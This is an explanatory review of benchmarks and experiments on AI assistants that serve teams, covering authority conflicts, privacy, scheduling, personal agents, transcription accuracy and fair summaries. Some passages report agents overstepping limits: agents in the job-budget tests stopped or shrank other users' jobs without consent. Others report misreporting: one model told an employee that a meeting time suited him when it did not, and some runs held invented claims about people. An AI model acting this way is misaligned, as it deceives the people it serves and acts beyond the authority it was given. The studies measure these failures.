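For newer models, the broadest test is Muses-Bench, which Yang and colleagues built and ran on 26 models. In its three parts, the assistant has to follow instructions from several people, control access to confidential information and arrange meetings.

In the first part, each simulated employee has an authority level from 1 to 10. Interns are at level 1, managers at 6 and chief executives at 9 or 10. The assistant must satisfy everyone if it can, and follow the person with the higher level when two instructions conflict. The instructions include requirements that software can check, such as keeping a report under 100 words.

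Nearly all the models met fewer requirements when people's instructions conflicted. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 91.2% for GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and from 94.2% to 86.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 86% to 62%. The models made these errors even though their instructions specified exactly whose request took priority, and real teams seldom set such exact rules.

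In the conflict cases, this score focuses on the requirements of the people with the highest authority, so an assistant can get full marks even if an intern loses every conflict. High accuracy shows that a model can follow a ranking, but the score doesn't measure whether the people at the bottom get a reasonable share.

Yang and colleagues state that the fixed ranking is a test setting, not a recommendation. They warn that relying on seniority alone can reinforce differences in power, and argue that authority should come from an explicit policy that people can inspect, based on who owns a task, who has delegated it and who has consented. People should also be able to contest the assistant's decisions.

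They also tested whether models defer to job titles. They gave the most authority to the person with the most junior title, usually an intern or a junior employee, and told four models that authority followed ownership of the task. Three did about as well as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 63.6%, which suggests it still went partly by seniority. A model like that could follow a director instead of the contractor in charge of a project, even though the team has written down who decides.

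Clearer instructions did not reliably help. Adding a verified list of people, roles and authority levels, along with a procedure for resolving conflicts, raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy by 7.3 points but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 5.8 points. Removing lower-ranking people's requests before the model saw them raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 15.3 points but did not help Qwen3-30B. In a real team, that filter would keep junior members' requests from reaching the assistant.

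The second part matters to members who have private reasons for their constraints. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never gave confidential information to the wrong person, but it correctly served only about 60% of the people entitled to it. Claude Sonnet 5 served 84% but was less secure, and its privacy score fell from 99.7% after the first round of conversation to 91.1% after the tenth. A member who mentions a medical appointment in January needs the assistant to keep using that fact, and to keep it secret, for much longer than a ten-round test lasts.

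### Meetings when people haven't said when they are free

Arranging meetings was the hardest part of Muses-Bench. GLM-5.3 did best, finding a valid time in 80.1% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each did so in about 69%. Everyone gave their availability at the start in half of the cases, and GLM-5.3 succeeded in 85.2% of these. Its success rate fell to 75.0% in the other half, where it had to ask for some of that information. The groups had between 2 and 20 members, and the models needed more rounds of conversation and succeeded less often with larger groups.

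One transcript shows how an assistant can ignore one team member's objection. Llama 3 70B, an older model, suggested meeting at 10:30 on Wednesday to six simulated employees. Four accepted, but Oliver asked for 11:00 or 13:00, and Rupert could manage only 11:00 or 14:00 because of critical system maintenance. Both had offered 11:00, but the model didn't suggest it. It booked 10:30, listed all six as attending and told Rupert that the time worked for him.

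The test at least counts this as a failure, but it would not have if Rupert's attendance had been optional, because a meeting counts as a success when the time suits everyone required to attend. Teams often mark part-timers and people in distant offices as optional, so the success rate may be high even when meetings exclude the members who most need protection. Yang and colleagues separately measure the share of all invitees who can attend.

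In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues kept the participants and their constraints the same but had a single organizer speak for everyone, using only what was in the participants' calendars. The success rates of the four models rose by 15 to 32 points, which suggests that the models had less trouble finding a time than keeping track of several people who each spoke for themselves. Appointing an organizer would make the assistant's job easier, but the organizer would then decide whose unrecorded needs to pass on to the assistant.

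In *ORG-AGENT*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the tracking instead. Their system divides a request into small steps, such as asking a person a question, making a decision or sending a reply. It records which steps depend on the results of others, carries them out in that order, and keeps notes on what it learns. If choosing a time depends on Rupert's answer, the system should wait for that answer first.

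With GPT-4o-mini, the system raised success in meetings with incomplete information from 37% to 60%. With the stronger DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, success rose from 75.9% to 78.7%, or three more successes in 108 meetings. Average scores across all of Muses-Bench rose by 4 to 8 points for the three models tested. The system also reduced the effect of group size. With GPT-4o-mini, each additional person lowered meeting success by about 1.7 points, compared with 4.6 for the model alone.

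Some members could still be worse off under the new system. Qwen3-32B's privacy score fell from 64% to 47%, and GPT-4o-mini gave confidential information to fewer of the people entitled to it. An average of meeting and privacy scores can rise even though it has become less safe to tell the assistant about a health problem.

Zhuang and colleagues also tested how well their system remembers group conversations. Using GPT-4o-mini, the system answered 44% of 745 questions correctly, compared with 38% for a standard keyword search. It got only 29% right when the questions were about facts or decisions that had since changed. An assistant with this weakness could keep scheduling around a member's old working hours for weeks after the member announced new ones. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and current ones may do better.

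### One shared assistant or several personal agents

Giving each member a personal agent seems a natural way to protect people whom a shared assistant might overlook, since everyone then has a representative. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared shared and personal agents in 77 scenarios. In one arrangement, a single coordinator received everyone's requests. In the others, each user had a separate agent, and the agents either could or couldn't message each other.

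The scenarios fall into four environments. Researchers share a limited budget for running AI jobs overnight, programmers try to get their changes into a software release before a deadline, patients need urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, and groups of people arrange a shared meal or trip. Paliskara and colleagues plan to publish the scenarios for all but the software release as a benchmark called MAMUBench. In the first three environments, the coordinator did better than agents that could send messages:

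| Environment and measure | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, personal agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, personal agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job budget: share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release: share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, when facts arrive over several calls: successful bookings | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

Agents that couldn't communicate achieved only 7% and 2% of the best possible value in the job budget environment. But at the clinic, agents without a message channel did as well as those with one, or better, for four of the five models tested. The agents without a channel could still read shared notes about the patients.

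The shared meals and trips are closest to Eli's situation. In each scenario, one person in a group of 4, 8 or 16 makes a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish or paying more than an equal share so that others can pay less. Nine of the 25 scenarios involve safety, such as when someone has to eat early because of a medication schedule. Each scenario tests whether the final order or booking respects the request. The coordinator respected the request about twice as often as the personal agents did, and also did better in the safety scenarios.

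The person's agent usually passed the request on. In 94% to 99% of the cases that ended in an order or booking, somebody had sent the request to the agent that placed it. But when that agent acted, it had the request in its working context in only 47% to 67% of cases. Even when the request arrived in time, the agents respected it in only 56% to 68% of cases, compared with 19% to 36% when it didn't. A representative is of limited use if the agent that makes the decision doesn't read its messages first.

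Agents also changed each other's entries. In 65% to 77% of the team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made an edit that went against the request, such as removing the item the person had asked for. More than half of the runs with the two Claude models contained an invented claim about somebody. A Claude model identified those claims, and Paliskara and colleagues didn't check its judgments against human judgments. They also didn't show that the edits or invented claims caused the poor results.

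### What a group score can hide

With the job budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times on average, and Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually had higher group scores than runs of the same scenario without it. The score adds up the value of the completed jobs, so it rises when an agent cancels a colleague's job to make room for a more valuable one, even if the colleague objects.

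Paliskara and colleagues therefore also report how evenly the results were spread, using Jain's index. In groups of four, Opus 5 produced more even results than Sonnet 5 and the GPT models. The index still doesn't show who lost out, and it leaves out runs in which all four people got nothing.

Another problem in large teams was that many agents never did anything. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5's agents and 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol's took some action during the run. In teams of sixteen, only 10% and 25% did. A member whose agent stays idle is not actually represented. A firm would have to record activity separately for each user to find out whether the same kinds of people end up with idle agents.

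### Which fixes worked

The best remedy depended on the cause of the failure. For the job budget, the researchers added a lead agent that had no jobs of its own and directed the others. Every version improved the results, and a lead told to rank jobs by value did better than the single coordinator in groups of four and eight. At the clinic, agents had offered patients a later date, a waiting list or advice instead of an urgent appointment. Firmer instructions to book the patient and to act on information from relatives raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for its coordinator.

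Having a lead made almost no difference to the shared meals and trips. Paliskara and colleagues reran cases in which Claude agents had ignored the request. Opus 5 succeeded in 45.5% of its cases when it simply tried again, and in 47.4% when only a lead could place the order. It succeeded in 73.1% when the software blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages. The same check raised Sonnet 5's success rate from 30.3% to 62.3%.

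A shared assistant could use the same check by refusing to confirm a meeting while any member's reply is unread. This would help someone whose objection arrives just before the booking. It wouldn't help someone who hasn't replied yet, and it wouldn't require the assistant to do what a member asks.

These results favor a shared assistant over personal agents without further support, at least when one system can see everyone's requests. The better-supported teams show that the gap isn't inevitable. The tests also leave out an important reason to want a personal agent, which is that members may not trust an employer-controlled system with everything they would tell their own agent.

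### Private calendars

*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests personal agents under stricter privacy. Five agents each manage one person's calendar, which the others can't see. They have to arrange five meetings in turn, each with three of the five people. Some existing commitments can't move, and moving any of the others carries a penalty. In the harder version, the penalty is between 1 and 3 points, depending on how disruptive the move is.

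DeepSeek V4 Pro arranged 84% of meetings in that version, the most of the seven models. A much simpler program arranged all of them. Each agent in that program sends the organizer a number for how disruptive each slot would be, and the organizer picks the slot with the lowest total. The drawback is that the organizer learns everyone's numbers. Another program, designed to reveal as little as possible, arranged only 49% of meetings and shared the disruption least evenly.

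GPT-5.4 Mini was one of the most discreet language models, but it caused the most avoidable disruption and distributed it least evenly. It mentioned the burdens or constraints of the person it represented in 6.3% of the messages that Zou and colleagues audited, compared with 29.2% for the other models. It shared that person's availability at least as often as the other models did. The people it represented took on an average of 1.49 points of avoidable disruption, while the averages for the other models ranged from 0.24 to 0.59. This comparison can't prove that withholding burdens and constraints caused the extra disruption, but it is a plausible explanation because the other agents had no information showing that a move would be disruptive.

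Llama 4 Maverick revealed even less by the study's measure and still had the most even distribution, so privacy and fairness don't have to conflict. Whether they do seems to depend on which facts an agent withholds. An agent can keep a hospital visit private and still tell the others that the commitment would be very hard to move. None of the models revealed private descriptions of this kind in the main tests. Eli's agent could likewise rule out slot A without mentioning the nursery.

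Zou and colleagues assume that agents report honestly. An agent that reports every commitment as hard to move would shift the disruption onto others, much like a team member who presents every preference as a constraint.

### The limits of simulated people

Most of these tests use language models to simulate the users, because studies with real people are slow. Papachristou and colleagues mention an earlier scheduling assistant whose user study took 18 months. The choice of simulating model can change the results. When Yang and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated employees, the success rates for meetings fell by 3 to 28 points, even though the assistants stayed the same. A figure such as 80.1% is useful for comparing assistants under the same conditions, but it doesn't predict how often an office would get a valid meeting time.

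Du's film ratings came from real people, but these people rated the films separately and never had to choose one together, so the data can't show which compromise they would have accepted.

Simulated people are also unusually cooperative. They are available whenever the assistant writes to them, and they generally answer its questions. On a real team, Eli may be asleep, a new hire may be reluctant to contradict a director, and someone who has lost ten times may have stopped objecting. Yang and colleagues varied their simulated employees' seniority, length of service and temperament, but their main scores are averages for each model, which don't show whether reserved newcomers did worse than impatient managers.

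Most of the tests also start over with each scenario, whereas quiet marginalization builds up over many decisions. CalBench comes closest to covering this because the same five agents arrange several meetings in a row, but its fairness score averages the gaps in burden over many separate games. A test for quiet marginalization would have to keep one person in the minority for about fifty decisions and count how often that person lost.

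## Whose views summaries and filters keep

In most of these tests, the assistant received people's wishes as text. On a real team, it often has to find them in a recorded meeting or a long chat, and many members then read its summary instead of the original.

The assistant transcribes any speech, selects the remarks worth keeping, condenses them into a few sentences and ranks the results by importance. Suppose Eli objects in a meeting to releasing software on Fridays. The transcript may garble his objection. The assistant may leave it out because few people raised it, or shorten it to "the team discussed the release date". Even if the digest includes the objection, it may appear so far down that nobody reads it.

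### Errors in the transcript

Transcription quality is usually measured by the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports this rate for 16 speech-recognition systems released between 2021 and 2025, using eight sets of English recordings. For each set, it compares a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the most errors. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese-accented English, or 18 to 52 extra errors in a 200-word contribution.

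Newer systems narrowed the gap significantly in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it widened again with the latest systems. Many of the speakers were reading prepared sentences, so the rates in meetings may differ.

*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) reports average error rates across four commercial speech recognition systems of 15% for white American speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for Yakama speakers (members of a Native American nation) and 23% for Chicanx speakers. Amazon's system had an error rate of 13% for the group it served worst, which was lower than Apple's, Google's or IBM's rate for white speakers.

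*What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) tested how well 11 openly available models transcribe interviews with people who stutter. Error rates, measured against the words each speaker meant to say, ranged from about 14% to 73%. The study did not include fluent speakers for comparison. Even the best model transcribed "you're a bully" as "you're bullied", which reverses the meaning.

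A wrong verb or name in a transcript can change who said or promised what, while a missing "um" does no harm. In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026), Harrington, Wormald and Buckley studied 13 men with non-standard British accents and found that errors made up about 10% of the transcribed text and often affected verbs and proper nouns. Three dictation systems tested in *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) got 82% to 90% of names right and 88% to 95% of other words.

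Errors can also affect what people think of the speaker. In *Lost in Transcription*, Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026) showed 207 people short talks with either accurate or faulty subtitles. Faulty subtitles lowered the speaker's average rating from about 3.9 to 3.5 out of 5, and the content's from about 4.2 to 3.8. The speaker's accent made no detectable difference, but the accents were computer-generated and listeners could barely tell them apart. These viewers could also hear the talk, whereas a colleague who reads only the meeting notes can't check them against what was said.

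Language models can compensate for some transcription errors. *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (2026) found that two models could work out who was talking to whom in meetings about as well from automatic transcripts with a 24% error rate as from accurate ones. However, many of the errors were missing fillers, and everyone in the meetings wore a headset microphone. A model can guess a garbled word when the rest of the discussion makes it predictable. An objection that nobody else raised is less predictable, so it may be harder to repair, though none of these studies tested this.

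### Four points from twenty comments

Suppose 20 people each comment on a plan to release software on Fridays, and the summary has room for four points. Seventeen support it. Five of them say customers would get fixes sooner, four say planning would be easier, four say testers would have more time, and four say Fridays would suit a partner company. Eli and two other engineers, who are on call at weekends, object that faults would appear on Saturdays.

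If the assistant selects the points with the most comments, it keeps the four supporting points and drops the objection, which has only three comments. Every sentence of the summary is accurate, but a reader would think everybody agreed.

Under proportional selection, each of the four points represents five people. If all 17 supporters agree with all four supporting points, the first three points selected represent 15 of them, leaving two supporters and three objectors for the last place. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) tested a procedure of this kind in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*. When no remaining point has enough support among unrepresented people, their procedure fills the place at random, so the objection would have an even chance. If the team gives the last place to the largest group left over, the objectors win it by three to two.

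| Selection rule | Supporting points kept | The objection |
|---|---|---|
| Most comments | 4 | Left out |
| Proportional, last place filled at random | 3 or 4 | Even chance |
| Proportional, last place to the largest group left over | 3 | Kept |
| One place reserved for dissent | 3 | Kept |

The last two rules give the same result here, but they would differ if Eli were the only objector. Four supporters would then be left over, outnumbering Eli, so only the reserved place would keep the objection. With a reserved place, however, somebody has to decide what counts as dissent, and a trivial complaint could displace a useful point. A longer summary also helps. With seven points, a group needs only three people to qualify for a place, so the original objectors would be certain of one.

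Hafid and colleagues compared rules for choosing which opinions to include in a summary, using opinions about protest from members of the US public. They counted how many participants approved of none of the chosen opinions. On the two most divisive questions, choosing the most popular opinions did no better than choosing at random, and sometimes did worse. Proportional rules did best when the summary had room for only two or three opinions. With more room, a rule that looked for the most varied opinions sometimes did better. Each participant had rated only a few opinions, so a model filled in many of the votes.

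### How well language models cover minority opinions

Language models usually summarize without an explicit rule for what to keep, so researchers have to compare the summaries with the original comments. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023) defined a fair summary as one that doesn't underrepresent any group's perspectives. It tested nine models on six datasets of social media posts, reviews and transcripts. Both the models' summaries and those written by people scored poorly for fairness, so going back to a human note-taker would not necessarily solve the problem for a team.

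*Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi, 2025) defines fairness more precisely, in two ways. Equal Coverage measures whether comments from different groups are equally likely to appear in a given summary. Coverage Parity measures whether the same group is over- or underrepresented across many summaries.

Suppose office staff write eight messages and remote staff write two, and a summary covers half the content of each office message but only a fifth of each remote one. Average coverage is 44%, so the office messages are 6 points above it and the remote ones 24 points below. The Equal Coverage score is the average of those two distances, 15 points, and a lower score is fairer. If the next summary reverses the differences, it also scores 15, but the differences cancel out across the two summaries, so the Coverage Parity score is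 0. If every summary underrepresents remote staff by the same amount, both scores stay at 15. Coverage Parity can therefore help detect when summaries repeatedly underrepresent a group, provided the assistant knows which group each writer belongs to.

The largest test of summaries of public opinion is *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), which compared 18 models on ten questions. For two of the questions, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions per question and asked respondents whether they thought their view differed from most Americans' views. They then scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

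People who considered themselves a minority scored lower with every model. The gap was as large as 0.08 on a question about tariffs and about 0.02 on one about AI's effect on people's lives. Randomly chosen groups differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so chance doesn't explain the result. When the researchers instead used software to find opinions with unusual content, the gaps were 0.03 and 0.04.

These gaps are consistent but fairly small, and the scores come from a model whose output correlates only moderately (about 0.48) with the human ratings it was trained on. The two methods also identified largely different people. Some people who felt they were in a minority held common views but expressed them hesitantly, with phrases such as "I'm not sure". A new hire who phrases an objection politely may have the same difficulty.

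In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) used material closer to a meeting, 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006. Five models summarized the debates. Another model then tried to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and the researchers compared the result with the original speech.

Most of the models neglected people who spoke in the middle of a debate. Gemma3 and Phi-4, the two smallest, left many of them out, while GPT-5 showed little sign of the problem. The summaries also represented left-of-center parties and English speakers more accurately than others. The language gap remained when the models worked from official English translations, so the translations or the method of comparison may explain part of it. A team could check whether early or late speakers appear in its notes more often than those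 who spoke in the middle.

### Attempts to make summaries fairer

Asking models to be fair works poorly. Cunningham and colleagues told the models to give every speaker equal attention. The instruction had no significant effect on the bias linked to speaking order, and it made GPT-5's summaries less accurate about speakers in general. Li and colleagues tried a fairness prompt on three small models. It improved coverage, but another model rated the summaries from two of the three as much worse.

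Training worked better. Li and colleagues produced several summaries of the same documents, some after removing a tenth of the documents that represented one view. They trained each model to prefer the fairest summary to the least fair one. This cut Coverage Parity scores by about two-thirds and Equal Coverage scores by 12% to 21%, without lowering overall quality. After training, summaries mostly stopped underrepresenting the same views repeatedly, but individual summaries still covered views unevenly. The tests used product reviews and tweets, not office discussions.

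A team that can't retrain its assistant can divide summarizing into stages. Cunningham and colleagues recommend having the model first take notes on each speech under fixed headings, such as the speaker's position and proposals, and then combine the notes under each heading before it writes the summary. This method reduced the effect of speaking order in all five models, but it did not remove the gaps between languages and parties.

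The assistant can also check a finished summary. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) applied voting methods to a summary made up of ten statements from a public consultation and found that it underrepresented calls to improve traffic flow. A similar check could flag the engineers' objection before the summary goes out.

### Credit, tasks and the order of messages

Minutes also record who proposed an idea and who has to act on it. Few studies appear to have directly measured how AI-written minutes assign credit or action items, and standard quality scores can miss mistakes in these assignments. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a summary that swapped two speakers' opinions got 0.72 on a common score, while an accurate paraphrase got only 0.62. Scoring each speaker separately put the paraphrase ahead, 0.56 to 0.50.

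Developers' instructions can also affect who gets credit. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) describes a tool whose summaries sometimes blurred the differences between speakers or completed one person's interrupted sentence with other people's words. To make the notes more specific, its developers told the model to credit an important opinion to the main person expressing it, not to those who merely agreed. That is reasonable if one person clearly had the idea. But if an intern suggests something in one sentence and a director then explains it for two minutes, the model may credit the director.

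None of these studies examined how an assistant ranks messages inside an organization. The results on popular opinions suggest that ranking by replies and reactions could repeat the majority's points. Eli's messages also arrive while most colleagues are asleep, so they may collect few early reactions however useful they are. A firm could test this by recording how often each member's messages reach the top of the digest.

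### Groups of models that agree too easily

An assistant could also simulate a discussion instead of summarizing one, for example to predict whether a team would accept a plan. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, tested how realistic such simulations are. Groups of people had discussed a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao replayed 100 of these discussions with one AI agent per person, each starting from the answer that person had given beforehand.

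Of the 45 human groups in which every member took part, 51.1% ended in full agreement. The simulated groups fully agreed 85.2% of the time with a model in chat mode, and 95.6% of the time with the same model in reasoning mode. However, when Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with neutral words, 74% of the simulated groups in reasoning mode agreed on a wrong answer.

This is a reason to distrust an assistant that skips a meeting because it has simulated the outcome. It doesn't show that AI-written summaries overstate agreement, because the agents were producing a new discussion, not describing an existing one. The result may not carry over even to simulated meetings, since the main tests used one model and a puzzle with a correct answer. On a subjective task, which is closer to most team disagreements, Shao's agents agreed less often than people did.

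The human data apply more directly to writing minutes. About a fifth of the participants never posted a message. The share of the 100 human groups that reached full agreement was 24% when those participants' last recorded answers were included, and 57% when only people who posted were counted. An assistant that writes "everyone agreed" after hearing from four of five members treats the fifth member's silence as agreement.

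### When equal space misleads

Protecting minority views can go too far. Li and colleagues give the example of a summary that overrepresents negative reviews and puts customers off a good product. If the summary of the Friday plan gave two points to each side, three people out of 20 would get half the space, and a manager might think the department was evenly split.

Equal Coverage doesn't require a reserved place for objectors. It gives each comment the same chance of appearing, so a view held by 15% of people gets about 15% of the coverage. A reserved place gives the objectors 25% of the points, which somewhat overstates their numbers, but the assistant can correct that impression by stating that 17 people support the plan and three oppose it. Readers then learn both how opinion divides and what the objection is.

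The number of people who raise an objection also doesn't determine how much it matters. The three engineers would be the ones repairing faults on a Saturday, and they may know how often Friday releases fail. If one member can't attend because of a nursery's closing time, the summary should say so even if 19 others are free.

Counts are useful only if they are accurate. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) notes that asking a model to work out how common each opinion is before it writes can improve coverage of minority views, but less consistently with smaller models. Letting members mark their own positions and having ordinary software count them would be safer. In a team of five, however, "one person objected" may identify Eli, so the assistant should ask him before including an objection he made in private.

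## Experiments with groups of people and a machine

An aggregation rule can look fair in theory and still fail because colleagues resent the result, and a well-worded objection achieves little if nobody responds to it. To see such reactions, researchers have to put people and a machine in a group. In some experiments the machine allocates turns or building blocks, or recommends something to the whole group. In others it joins the discussion, either to argue a case or to help quieter members make theirs.

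### A guaranteed share of turns

Suppose an assistant assigns bugs to engineers and tracks who fixes them fastest. If speed is its only goal, it will soon send nearly everything to one engineer, and a new hire who had a slow first week may never get another chance. In *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates*, Claure, Chen and colleagues (2020) proposed an algorithm that prevents this by guaranteeing every member a minimum share of the turns.

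The multi-armed bandit is a standard problem in machine learning, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and must decide before each pull whether to play the one that has paid best so far or find out more about the others. In the version for teams, members replace the machines, giving someone a turn replaces a pull, and the payout is how well that person does.

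The main version of the algorithm has four steps:

1. Everyone gets one turn, which provides a first observation of each person.
2. The algorithm divides the remaining turns into blocks. If the floor is *v*, each block has 1/*v* turns, so a floor of 25% means blocks of four.
3. In each block, it reserves one turn for each person.
4. It gives every other turn to the person with the highest index:

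index = average score so far + 2 × √(ln *T* / *n*)

Here *T* is the total number of turns in the task and *n* is the number this person has had. The second term is a bonus for people about whom little is known. In a task with 30 turns, this bonus is 3.7 after a person's first turn and 1.2 after their tenth, while the scores run from 0 to 1.

With two people and a floor of 25%, the algorithm can assign two turns in each block of four by skill, so the stronger person can get up to 75% of all turns. A floor of 33% lowers that maximum to 67%, and at 50% the two people alternate. In larger teams, the same floor leaves fewer turns to assign by skill. For Eli's team of five, a floor of 10% reserves half of all turns, and a floor of 20% reserves all of them.

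Nobody with a floor of 25% waits more than three turns, because the reserved turns come at fixed points in each block. Claure and colleagues also describe a version that meets the floor by lottery. It gives each person the same minimum share on average, but if the algorithm always favors the other player, someone with a floor of 25% has about a 6% chance of getting none of the next ten turns.

They prove that the algorithm gives few of its unreserved turns to weaker players while it learns who is stronger. The proof compares the algorithm with an ideal one that has the same reserved turns, so it leaves out the points lost to the floor. Suppose a strong player scores 10 points a turn and a weak player scores 6. Without a floor, the best possible average is 10. With floors of 25%, 33% and 50%, it is 9, 8.7 and 8. Giving both players equal turns therefore lowers the team's score by a fifth,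 provided that each plays equally well however often they get a turn.

### The Tetris experiment

Claure and colleagues tested the algorithm on pairs of strangers who played a cooperative version of Tetris online. They recruited 290 people and analyzed the data from 282. In each of 30 turns, one player controlled seven falling pieces while the other watched. The algorithm, which the instructions called a robot, decided who went next, with a floor of 25%, 33% or 50% on each player's share of the turns. The researchers defined the weak player as the one who had performed worse by the end.

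Weak players trusted the system significantly more with a floor of 33% than with one of 25% (p = 0.037). They also trusted it more at 50% than at 25%, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.061). Their ratings of the distribution's fairness did not differ significantly between the three floors.

A later comparison did show a difference in perceived fairness between weak and strong players. With a floor of 25%, weak players rated the fairness of their own share at 3.97 out of 7, and strong players rated theirs at 4.82. The gap was not significant at the two higher floors. Some players seem to have accepted an unequal split because the aim was a high team score. One wrote that the other player was much better and so deserved more pieces.

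The floors also differed less in practice than you'd expect from their percentages. In such a short game, the bonus for having had few turns is large, so the algorithm kept returning to the weak player even when the floor didn't require it. With a floor of 33%, weak players got only slightly fewer pieces than strong ones. With a floor of 25%, several got less than 30%. The researchers left out a condition with no floor because it had produced much the same shares in pilot games as the 25% floor. The experiment therefore compares equal or nearly equal treatment with moderately unequal treatment, and can't show how people would react to getting one turn in twenty.

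Claure and colleagues expected higher floors to lower team scores, but they found no significant difference, and the median score was higher with higher floors. With only about 47 pairs for each floor, they could have missed a modest loss. Another possible explanation is that weak players do better when they get more turns. They tended to score less per turn when the floor was lower, perhaps because people who spend most of the game watching make less effort. If so, the simple calculation above overstates how much a floor lowers the team's score, because part of the weak player's weakness comes from being left out.

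The algorithm can disadvantage new hires. It treats skill as constant and averages all of a person's past scores, so early mistakes still count against someone who has since improved. Claure and colleagues suggest adapting methods that consider only recent turns. A floor ensures that there are recent turns to consider, though they may not be worth having.

### Effects on relations between teammates

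An unequal split can also damage relations between the people who receive it. In *Robot Assisted Tower Construction* (2018), Jung and colleagues had a robot, secretly controlled by a researcher, hand out blocks to people building a tower together. The distribution affected how satisfied team members were with their relationships, but not how well they did the task. In one exchange, the robot's routine movement of a block looked like a rejection of one participant and put that person in an awkward position in front of the others.

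*Designing for Fairness in Human-Robot Interactions* (Claure, 2024) reviews this work and later experiments. People who received more from a machine felt empowered over their teammates. Dividing work unequally could therefore change how teammates treat each other as well as what each of them gets done.

In another experiment that Claure describes, a participant and a robot competed in a version of Space Invaders while a second robot spent more time helping one of them. The timing of the unfair help influenced how participants' views of its fairness changed during the game. Two schedules that give each person the same total help could therefore provoke different reactions, and averages alone would not be enough to predict them.

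*Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) draws on a theory that people judge something unfair when they believe that someone is worse off, that another party's conduct is responsible, and that this conduct violates a moral principle. The theory fits the mixed reactions to the Tetris game. A player who believed that the better player deserved more turns could notice getting fewer without seeing anything wrong in it. Employees who think this way may not complain when they repeatedly lose out.

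### Which recommendations people call fair

Eli's problem concerns a choice that affects everyone, rather than how to divide turns. In *Consensus vs. Dissent*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026) asked 284 people to judge such choices. Participants saw how the members of fictitious five-person groups had rated restaurants, along with a recommendation for each group. They then said how far they agreed that the recommendation was fair to everyone, that the members would be satisfied and that the members would agree on it.

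Each participant saw recommendations from only one of seven methods. Six were fixed rules, including the sum rule, the worst-off rule, taking turns and "most pleasure", which goes by the highest rating any one member gives. The seventh used a language model to pick one of the six rules for each group. Scores could range from −3 to 3.

| Method | Fair to everyone | Members satisfied | Members would agree |
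|---|---|---|---|
| Model picks the rule | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Taking turns | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Sum rule | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Worst-off rule | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Approval voting | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Majority | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Most pleasure | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

The worst-off rule scored no higher for fairness than the sum rule, even though it protects Eli and the sum rule doesn't. However, the differences between the top four methods were small compared with the spread of individual answers. The group's composition had a much clearer effect than the method.

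In one type of group, four members had similar tastes and a fifth had different ones, as in Eli's team. The model chose the sum rule for two of the four groups of this type and taking turns for the other two. Participants expected members to be more satisfied with the model's choices than with those of the majority rule or most pleasure. They also expected members to be more likely to agree on the model's choices than on the majority rule's. Waterschoot and colleagues report no significant difference in fairness ratings for these groups. Across all types of group, participants judged the model's choices fairer than the majority rule's. In groups split into two camps, they also judged them fairer than the sum rule's.

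To build this method, the researchers trained Olmo 3, a small open model, on 890 ratings that people gave in an earlier study with the same design. The model produces five imitation ratings per question for each rule's recommendation, and the system picks the recommendation with the highest average. The model succeeded with groups it had never seen, which makes this a fair test of whether it can predict how people will rate a recommendation.

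Such predictions offer Eli limited protection. The participants were outsiders who would never eat at the restaurants, so a model trained on their answers learns what onlookers will accept. The model also chooses the rule only after seeing everyone's ratings. In the scenarios, the group had already visited the top three restaurants on the list, so participants judged each method's fourth choice. That may have made some rules look better or worse than they would in a single decision.

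### One junior, three seniors and an AI

In many teams the problem starts earlier, because a member with less power doesn't say what they want. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways an AI system could help. They recruited 96 people in South Korea and formed 24 groups, each with three seniors and one junior chosen at random.

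The groups discussed in an online chat whom to promote to team leader and which contractor to hire. The seniors' instructions favored a safe option and the junior's favored a bolder one. Seniors would also decide whether the junior got a bonus, so the junior had a reason not to annoy them. (Everyone received the same pay in the end.)

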